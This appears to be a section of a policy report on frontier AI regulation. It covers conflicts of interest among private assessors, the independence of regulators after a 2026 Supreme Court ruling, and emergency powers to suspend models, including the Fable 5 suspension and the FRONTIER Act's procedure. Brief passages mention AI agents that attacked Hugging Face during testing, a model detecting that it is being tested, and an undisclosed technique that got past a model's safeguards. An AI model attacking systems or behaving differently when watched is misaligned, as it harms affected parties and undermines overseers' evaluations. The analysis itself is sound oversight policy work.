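Research on credit ratings gives some reason to worry that private testers competing for clients would become more lenient. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in the ordinary corporate bond market. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. The study concerns bonds rather than AI models, but clients in both markets choose who judges them.

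Private testers can be frank when their income doesn't depend on the client, as METR was about the Hugging Face attack.

### Making private testing harder to corrupt

The best experimental evidence on how to use private auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that, for one common pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while independent checks showed that 59% were.

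The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the auditing rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the old rules to falsely report that a factory was within the pollution limit. The factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution.

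The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. It is also easier to check a pollution reading with a second measurement than to check an assessment of an AI model's danger. But the FRONTIER Act shares a flaw with Gujarat's original arrangement, because in both the company chooses and pays the outsider who assesses it.

**Assigned assessors.** Congress considered assigning assessors as a remedy in credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken under which a board would have chosen which agency first rated each mortgage security. The final law replaced it with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. The Under Secretary could assign IVOs to developers in the same way and change the assignments every few years. This would require several good IVOs. With only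 two, a developer would always know which one was next, and moving an assessor to a rival would raise worries about trade secrets.

Under pooled funding, developers would pay a compulsory fee into a fund that pays the assessors, so no single developer could reward a lenient assessor or withhold money from a strict one. Pooling offers less protection against developers acting together, since they could lobby Congress for a lower fee. Nguyen and colleagues go further and would have companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the people who define what "safe" means. Companies would commit both the money and access to their models for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

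The FRONTIER Act already does well at guaranteeing assessors access. But Boeing's representatives had excellent access and still failed to pass on what they knew, so access helps only when the assessor has a duty to report upwards and no reason to stay silent.

**Published methods.** If assessors published their methods, other researchers could find mistakes in them and the government could compare assessors. But publishing too much is risky. Credit rating agencies shared their models for rating complex securities, and banks used them to design deals that only just qualified for the top grade. An IVO could publish how it chose its tests, how it scored them and how often they gave a false result, while keeping the questions secret. Hassabis wants his standards body to keep its own secret tests for the same reason.

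**Government re-testing.** Suppose five very large developers each receive two reports a year, and one careless IVO writes two of the ten. If government testers repeat three assessments chosen at random, the chance that they miss both of the careless ones is:

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 47%

They would have a 53% chance of checking at least one of that IVO's reports in a year, and a 78% chance over two years. Re-testing half of the ten reports would raise the one-year chance to 78%. With so few developers, the government could even repeat part of every assessment, which no regulator of thousands of factories could do.

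The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it doesn't require a different organisation to do it. An IVO that missed a danger the first time could easily miss it again. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, whose staff could do the re-testing. This would take less time and money than testing every model from the beginning, but the staff would need enough skill to disagree with the private assessors.

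## How independent should the regulator be of the government of the day?

Government testers with the skill to contradict a private assessor may still be unable to contradict the politicians they work for. A president might want to keep a dangerous model on sale because an election is close, or withdraw a safe one because its developer has criticised him. Legislators can protect a regulator from such pressure in several ways, but in June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the strongest of these for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably for most federal agencies that regulate companies.

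### Independence in law and in practice

The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, was the standard American example of an independent agency for ninety years. Its five commissioners come from both main parties and serve seven-year terms, so a new president inherits some he did not choose. By law, the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A board also makes secret interference harder, because anyone who wants a favour has to persuade several people.

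A regulator's independence also depends on its funding and legal powers. An agency that relies on Congress for yearly funding can lose staff after an unpopular decision, so Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draw its budget from the Federal Reserve. An agency that can go to court in its own name doesn't need another department's approval to enforce its rules. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would lack this power.

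Agencies with legal independence don't always have it in practice. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used appointments of chief executives at Western European regulators as a rough sign of political influence. Agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be freer of that influence. But the rule of law in each country also mattered, as did the number of parties or institutions whose agreement the government needed to change policy. Appointment records are an imperfect measure because they don't show whether ministers privately pressure chief executives already in the job.

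Politicians can respond to a regulator's legal independence by appointing allies to run it. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined about 700 senior appointments in 16 Western European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more legal independence. A minister who can't give orders to an agency's head has more reason to choose a sympathetic one.

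The independence of some American regulators rested on custom. The statute that created the Securities and Exchange Commission does not say when a president may dismiss a commissioner, but presidents and courts long assumed that he needed a good reason. Justice Elena Kagan noted in May 2025 that no president since the 1950s had tried to remove such officials without legitimate cause, The Washington Times (2025) reported. By then President Trump had dismissed several. Congress had also protected the consumer bureau's funding from legislators who might want to cut off its money, but not from the bureau's own head. In February 2025 its acting head, who was also the president's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

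### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because the president must see that the laws are carried out and so needs control over the people who do it. The Court made an exception nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, after President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any of the reasons the law allowed. It decided that the FTC's work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the president, so Congress could protect FTC commissioners from being fired without one of those reasons.

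Congress gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of agencies. The Court began to doubt its reasoning in 1988, when it acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as at least partly executive. By the 2020s it recognised only two exceptions to the president's power to dismiss officials, one for expert boards without substantial executive power and one for junior officials with limited duties and no say over policy.

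In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on firing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use it must answer to him.

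Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the Constitution never mentions dismissal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow and says the administration had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI agency would have no comparable history to rely on.

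### What Congress can still give an AI regulator

The Court counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding rules for companies, judging cases against them and suing them on behalf of the United States. A frontier AI regulator with real power over developers would do at least one of these, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its heads at will.

| Protection | Could a federal AI regulator with binding powers have it? |
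|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Almost certainly not |
| Fixed terms | Yes, but the president could end them early |
| A board with members from both parties | Probably, but the president could dismiss the other party's members |
| Senate approval of its heads | Yes |
| A minimum number of members or a large majority for decisions | Probably |
| Funding outside the yearly budget | Yes, but its head could decline to use it |
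| Duties to consult, publish and give reasons | Yes |

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority for some decisions, so that they would normally need support from the minority party. Suppose a five-member AI board needs four votes to act, and three members belong to the president's party. If the president fires the other two, the remaining three cannot punish a company he dislikes. But they cannot restrain a dangerous model either, so the president can stop the regulator from acting by leaving the two seats empty.

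Congress could instead let three members impose a restriction but require four votes to lift one. That would make it harder for a president to weaken safety rules, but would do less to stop him from using them against an opponent.

Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. The ruling did not rule out protecting officials who exercise no executive power from dismissal, so the head of a laboratory that only tested models and published the results might qualify. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has firmer protection because it belongs to Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a fifteen-year term. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The GAO could therefore publish a finding that a model was dangerous, but it could not order the developer to act. American law makes it hard for one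 federal body to have both power over developers and firm protection from the president.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, who would therefore probably count as an "inferior officer", an official who answers to someone below the president. The Court did not decide how far Congress can protect such officials. But the exception for officials with no say over policy probably wouldn't apply, because the Under Secretary would write rules for a whole industry.

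### Control without dismissal

Trump began tightening control over independent agencies well before the ruling. In February 2025 he ordered them to submit important draft rules to the White House and to follow the president's and the Attorney General's interpretation of the law. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to separate nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. In May President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Three weeks later he fired one of its Democratic commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no reason.

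Both parties had complained about slow reactor licensing, and Congress had told the NRC in 2024 to become more efficient. Faster decisions can be just as safe, but an official who has just seen a colleague lose his job may be less willing to miss a deadline when a safety question needs more work. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if the White House gave it 30 days to review each model.

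### Three forms of political control

CAISI has no statute of its own, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change its name and priorities in June 2025 with an announcement. He complained then that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer* describes a September 2026 order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", after which the centre was renamed again. How easily the centre's work can change matters more than its name. Its parent, NIST, had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these did not provide for public transparency, so officials could stop publishing test reports without breaking the agreements.

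The centre has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in temporary charge (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some people welcome closer contact with the White House because it could bring the centre more influence and money.

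The Super Intelligence Force openly puts politicians in charge. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The FTC's chairman is also a member, and the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). Congress designed the FTC to be independent, but its chairman now sits on a body that answers to the president.

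The Force coordinates policy rather than regulating companies. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its advice is due at the start of February 2027. The Force might recommend fairly strict rules. Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering compulsory incident reports.

Political officials may also hear about criminal and civil cases early. The Justice Department has created an AI task force as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it before they bring charges or settle a case involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could prevent two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways. It could also give political appointees a chance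 to protect a favoured company, although the task force's founding memorandum also directs it to help preserve public safety.

Europe's AI Office has a firmer legal basis, because the EU AI Act sets out what the Office enforces and only legislators can change that. But the Act defines the Office as a function of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss them all with a two-thirds vote. These rules protect the Office from a French or German minister who wants to help a national company, but not from the Commission's other priorities.

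One of those priorities is to promote European AI. In 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment, and the Office has staff who work on innovation. The Commission also runs EU trade policy. In September 2025 it delayed a competition fine against Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner was worried about American tariffs, then imposed a fine of €2.95 billion a few days later. The Office could face similar pressure over an American model. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, so it is odd that legislators did not separate the Office from the people who promote the industry.

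### The argument for political control

An elected leader who controls the regulator can't blame it for his own decisions. If a president releases a model that causes a disaster, voters at least know whom to punish. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* relied on Alexander Hamilton's argument that sharing executive power tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". It also doubted that agencies free of the president were independent, because they often became more obedient to Congress.

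This argument is stronger for security decisions. Restricting a model might reveal what American spies know, provoke another government or deprive the armed forces of a useful tool. A technical board has neither the information nor the authority to weigh all these risks. It would be strange for an unelected official to make such a choice alone.

Voters can punish a president only for decisions they know about. Hamilton praised a single executive both for acting with secrecy and for making misconduct easier to discover, but these advantages conflict when the evidence about a model is classified. Elections are also a crude way to judge a regulator, because voters have to weigh the economy and every other issue at the same time, and a president in his second term cannot stand again. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment showed the administration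 treating model safety as a security matter that needed discretion and secrecy. He wanted officials to explain their decisions in public.

### The argument for independence

The main danger of political control is that officials will use safety powers for other purposes. In April 1971, for example, President Richard Nixon telephoned the deputy attorney general and ordered him to drop an appeal in an antitrust case against ITT, a large conglomerate. Nixon backed down within days, and the public did not learn of his order until 1973. In the meantime, ITT promised money for the next Republican convention, although investigators never proved that it had bought a favour.

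A president could do the same with an AI company, which might be especially exposed because it may depend on the government for contracts, export licences and permission to build data centres. Even without a threat, its managers might avoid criticising a president who could delay their next model.

Short-term pressure is a less dramatic problem but probably a more common one. Delaying a popular model annoys its users at once, while the accident that the delay prevents never appears in the news. Majone described this difficulty with keeping promises. A regulator with secure tenure can more easily accept the blame for a delay.

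Independence matters most for findings of fact, such as whether a model helped testers to make a weapon. A Commerce Secretary could publicly defend allowing the release of a model that had done so, but nobody else could judge that decision if the Secretary had ordered the test report rewritten.

### Safeguards that survive dismissal at will

A duty to give reasons restrains even officials whom a president can fire. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Secretary from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason he gave appeared to be "contrived". The president could fire him at any time, but the Court could still compare his explanation with his department's own records. An AI regulator that had to publish its reasons and keep the test results behind them could be challenged in the same way.

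Congress would have to make sure that courts could hear challenges to the government's restrictions on AI models. The export control law, which the government used against Anthropic's models in June 2026, exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. If a president could still use that law to restrict models, he could avoid all the safeguards in a new AI law. Congress could prevent this by requiring the government to follow the new law's procedure whenever it restricted an American model for safety reasons.

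Reporting duties are useful only if breaking them has consequences. By law, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. An AI law could make a reporting duty more effective by requiring the regulator to send its test results to Congress on fixed dates, without White House approval.

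Congress could also require the regulator to publish any instructions it receives from politicians. German law already requires this for general instructions from the economics ministry to the Federal Cartel Office. A president could still tell the AI regulator to stop investigating a company, but doing so secretly would be illegal.

All of this depends on career staff who will keep an honest record. Civil service law protects most federal employees from dismissal for political reasons, so a tester can report a result that the head of the agency dislikes. That protection is weakening. In April 2025 the administration proposed to make about 50,000 civil servants who influence policy much easier to dismiss. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the *Slaughter* ruling was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The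 Congressional Research Service says more cautiously that the ruling may affect civil servants' protection.

Until the courts decide, Congress could make results harder to suppress by requiring testers to send each signed report to the GAO and a security-cleared committee on the day they finish it. Those copies would remain even if the report's author were fired.

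## Should the regulator be able to block or withdraw a model?

A test report cannot stop a developer from using or releasing a dangerous model, even if Congress holds a secure copy of the report, so somebody must have the power to do so. Legislators can grant that power in several ways. If they require approval before release, a developer may not offer a model until the regulator agrees. If they require a licence, the regulator checks the company's staff, security and procedures, and can withdraw its permission to train or release any model. If they allow emergency orders, the regulator can stop a model that the developer could lawfully use or sell before the order.

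These powers differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under an approval system, the model stays off the market, so the developer has to produce the evidence, whereas under an emergency power the model stays on sale and officials have to find the evidence themselves. A licensed company can release new models without seeking permission for each one. Revoking its licence would stop its safe models along with the dangerous one, and a government with only a few frontier developers might never dare to do it.

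American drug law shows how much this default matters. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for a sedative called thalidomide. She kept asking for more data, restarting the 60-day period each time, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. OpenAI's blueprint is closer to the 1938 rule, because it would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

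### How drug approval produces evidence

The 1962 law also required companies to show that their drugs worked. Companies usually test a drug on animals, then on a small group of people, and finally in trials that compare hundreds or thousands of patients taking it with similar patients who are not. FDA reviewers receive the data and can reanalyse it. Few companies would pay for all this if they could sell the drug without it. When the government reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market under the old law, it judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for twenty years.

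The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, attributes the FDA's strength to its control over market entry. A large technology company can treat a fine as a routine cost, but a drug company that fails to get approval can't sell its drug. The FDA can also ban people from the drug industry for falsifying records. A similar ban might do more than a fine, which shareholders would pay, to deter an AI manager from hiding a bad test result.

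AI Now also treats the FDA as a warning. It cites a 2022 estimate that companies' fees pay for 65% of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates with the industry over how to use the money and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a 30-day limit on reviewing frontier models could have a similar effect.

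In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered whether the same approach would suit frontier models. They defined approval regulation as a government licence that depends on a minimum amount of experimentation, and thought that simply copying it would work badly for AI. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but an AI model is hard to define as a product. Nobody can list all the harms that frontier AI might cause, let alone estimate their odds, and those harms could spread from one person or system to another. Several companies may also train, adapt and sell versions of the same model, which makes it unclear who should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell wanted governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

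The difficulty of estimating the odds is probably the most serious of these. Drug trials work because the patients in them resemble the patients who will take the drug later. Attackers don't behave like a sample of ordinary users, because they search for the one request that gets past the safeguards. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Approval could still produce useful evidence. A regulator could require a trial in which some novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's help and others use only the internet. The result would show how much the model helped, though not the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer might not pay for such a trial unless it had to.

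AI Now raises the separate problem of where the AI market begins. It asks whether every company that builds AI for its own use should count, which would make Walmart an AI company. An AI developer can use a model for its own research before releasing it, whereas a drug company earns nothing from a drug until it sells it. A check at release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

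### Two ways to be wrong

An official who can stop models may allow one that causes a disaster, or block a safe one that would have done some good. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 US drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half, although other researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes.

Drug regulators have usually had more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can take legal action, while a patient who dies waiting for a good drug may never learn that it existed. This changes when the patients who are waiting organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency announced quicker procedures that month.

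The official's bias may depend on whether the model has been released. Hardly anyone outside the company misses a model before its release, so an official who would be blamed for a disaster has little to lose by waiting. After release, withdrawing a model can anger many users. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An official might therefore leave a model on sale that she would never have approved.

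### When is a hold worth its cost?

Suppose officials want four more weeks to test a model because they fear an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. Each week of delay costs the public and the developer $10 million in lost benefits.

Cost of the hold: 4 × $10 million = $40 million

Break-even chance: $40 million ÷ $1 billion = 4%

On these figures, the hold is worthwhile if it has more than a 4% chance of preventing the damage. That chance is lower than the chance that the model is dangerous, because the testers may not find the flaw. If the model has a 10% chance of causing the accident, and four weeks of testing has a 30% chance of preventing it, the hold has only a 3% chance of preventing the damage and isn't worth its cost. Extending the hold for another four weeks would be worthwhile only if it added more than 4 percentage points to that chance, and the testers will probably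 have found the easiest flaws already.

Applying this rule would be routine if everybody knew the chance, but suppose the officials agree only that it is somewhere between 1% and 10%. One official treats every figure in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of 5.5%, so she wants to hold the model. Her colleague treats every doubling as equally likely, so he thinks the chance is as likely to be between 1% and 2% as between 5% and 10%. This gives an average of 3.9%, so he would release the model. They have the same evidence and the same formula, and no test result can settle which of them is right, so whoever chooses the assumption in effect decides whether the model is released.

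The cost of delay is uncertain too. At $100 million a week, the break-even chance would rise to 40%. The developer knows most about the cost and has a reason to exaggerate it. Legislators could write the assumptions into law, for example by telling officials to use the highest credible estimate of danger. With estimates this vague, that rule might keep nearly every new model off the market. If they leave the assumptions open, legislators have to trust officials' judgement and make them explain it.

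Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI prefers to put off most restrictions until governments know more. In a July article, Bullock (2026) argues that governments should first hire technical staff, require companies to report what they know and protect whistleblowers, so that they can act competently if a serious danger appears. He admits that libertarians may not trust a government to leave new powers unused.

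### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government had done little of this preparation when it acted against Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company needed an individual licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world and "until further notice". According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence.

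Lutnick's order was formally a licence requirement, but it amounted to a recall because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained.

The Commerce Department has often sent private letters like this one to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. It was also the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

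The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but restricted access for foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither the rule nor the law clearly covers someone in Toronto who types a question and reads the answer, because the model's weights never leave the company's servers.

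Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the government's authority plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count as controlled technology. But he pointed out that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. The Commerce Department also could not have relied on judges to accept its reading of the law. AI Now explains that since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

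No court ruled on any of this. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government over the export controls on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped its case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

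The two sides also disagreed about what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein relays Sacks's account that officials asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the technique essentially asked the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model. If Sacks is right, the company had some warning, but an informal request does not adequately replace a hearing.

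Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticised the suspension of Fable 5 as improvised and lacking due process. He objected that officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had used powers designed for other purposes, creating what he called a "de facto licensing regime". He did not claim that the suspension itself was wrong, since that depended on how serious the weakness was. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

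The way the suspension ended supports Bullock's description. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for its future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He kept the right to restore them if the company broke its commitments. The order lasted 18 days and applied to two models, but it left Anthropic with duties covering models it had not yet released. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria.

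### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, with its usual threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

This trigger is broader than it sounds, because the risk has to be imminent but the harm apparently does not. A model that creates a real chance today of a disaster next year could arguably qualify. The bill also sets no minimum probability. Private assessors have to compare a model's benefits with its risk, but the Secretary could suspend a model without considering the downsides of suspending it.

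An order would at first be provisional. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. If both sides used all the time available, an order would proceed as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Four congressional committees must have a copy and the preliminary reasons |
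| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the outcome of that hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but would need a new written finding based on the current facts. Developers could ask the Secretary to remove an order at any stage, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

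An order could shut a model down completely, or it could apply only to certain users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly acted together with them. If the developer had already published the weights, others who had downloaded them could keep using the model.

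Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the bill's usual maximum. A company that defied a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. Anyone who broke an order wilfully could also go to prison for up to ten years.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In the federal procurement rules for suspending government contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer.

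A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was unlawful or arbitrary. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless a developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so an identical suspension could begin and end without a judge examining it. The Secretary would also not have to publish a provisional order. The public would receive an explanation if the Secretary lifted the order early, but nothing if it lapsed.

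The bill would still have helped Anthropic by giving it the government's evidence and a hearing. It would have helped Legion less, because only the developer could ask for a hearing.

The bill would also stop the president and every federal agency from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would block much, but perhaps not all, of the route Lutnick took. A future Secretary could claim that an export restriction was about foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick's citations suggested, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason.

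### Who should have to go to court?

The emergency power in the SAFE AI outline may be narrower than the FRONTIER Act's because the danger must be "immediate", but its limits are unclear without a full text.

ARI has a more detailed plan. Senior officials in named offices could halt a model's development, internal use or release, require a specific fix, or recall a model already on sale. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To get the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

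| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act, July text | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No reason given | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Automatic end | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
| Evidence needed | None stated | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | Substantial evidence in court |
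| Who has to start a court case | The developer or a customer | The developer, after a final order | The government |

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before any suspension. That protects developers best, but a model could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepared the case. ARI's plan would let officials act first but still require the government to go to court. If developers had to bring the case instead, many doubtful orders could go unchallenged, because a developer might not want to sue an agency that will review its next model.

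However, ARI's blueprint contains a second way to stop a model, which may matter more. Developers would have to write the conditions for stopping work into their safety frameworks. If there was a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until somebody resolved it. Engineers often disagree about safeguards, so this could come close to requiring approval for each model. The 72-hour limit applies only to emergency orders, so this kind of halt would need its own deadline.

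### Safeguards for an emergency power

Officials should probably need more evidence for longer orders. Suppose suspending a model costs $10 million a week and might prevent $1 billion of damage. A three-day suspension would cost about $4.3 million, so a chance of about 0.4% of preventing the damage would justify it. A 90-day suspension would cost about $129 million and would need a chance of about 13%. Officials could therefore suspend a model for a few days on a credible warning, but would need much stronger evidence to continue.

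Automatic expiry forces a review of an order that officials might otherwise leave in place out of caution. It can also end an order against a dangerous model because the tests took too long. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so a Secretary with unfinished tests on day 45 would have to let the order lapse or claim more certainty than the evidence supported. Allowing one short extension, with a judge's permission, would ease this problem.

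An outside body could quickly review a regulator's emergency orders, as happens in US aviation. When the FAA suspends an airline's or a pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days, and the suspension normally stays in force while the board decides. Under the same timetable, Anthropic could have had an answer by 19 June, eleven days before the government lifted its controls. An AI version would need reviewers who understood the tests and could see secret evidence.

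The regulator can wait to publish its evidence until the developer has fixed the weakness, but it should publish the evidence for every order, including provisional ones that lapse. Anthropic claimed in June that other companies' models could do what the government feared from Fable 5. If the government had published its evidence in the autumn, independent researchers could have tried the same technique on those models. They might have found that officials had singled out one company for a common flaw, or that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. Officials who expected that check would also have had a reason to compare the models themselves before sending the letter.

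## Should there be one national regulator or several?

The National Transportation Safety Board can check the FAA's emergency orders because it is a separate agency. A frontier AI regulator would face a similar check only if legislators created a second body or left some power with the states. Critics call such arrangements duplication, and they are partly right about the costs.

### What a single body does better

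Skilled testers are scarce, so it matters how a government divides them. Suppose it hires 100. A single regulator could assign about 33 to each of three dangers, such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. If five agencies each covered all three dangers and split the testers evenly, each team would have six or seven people. A team that small can read a developer's test report, but it would struggle to repeat the tests.

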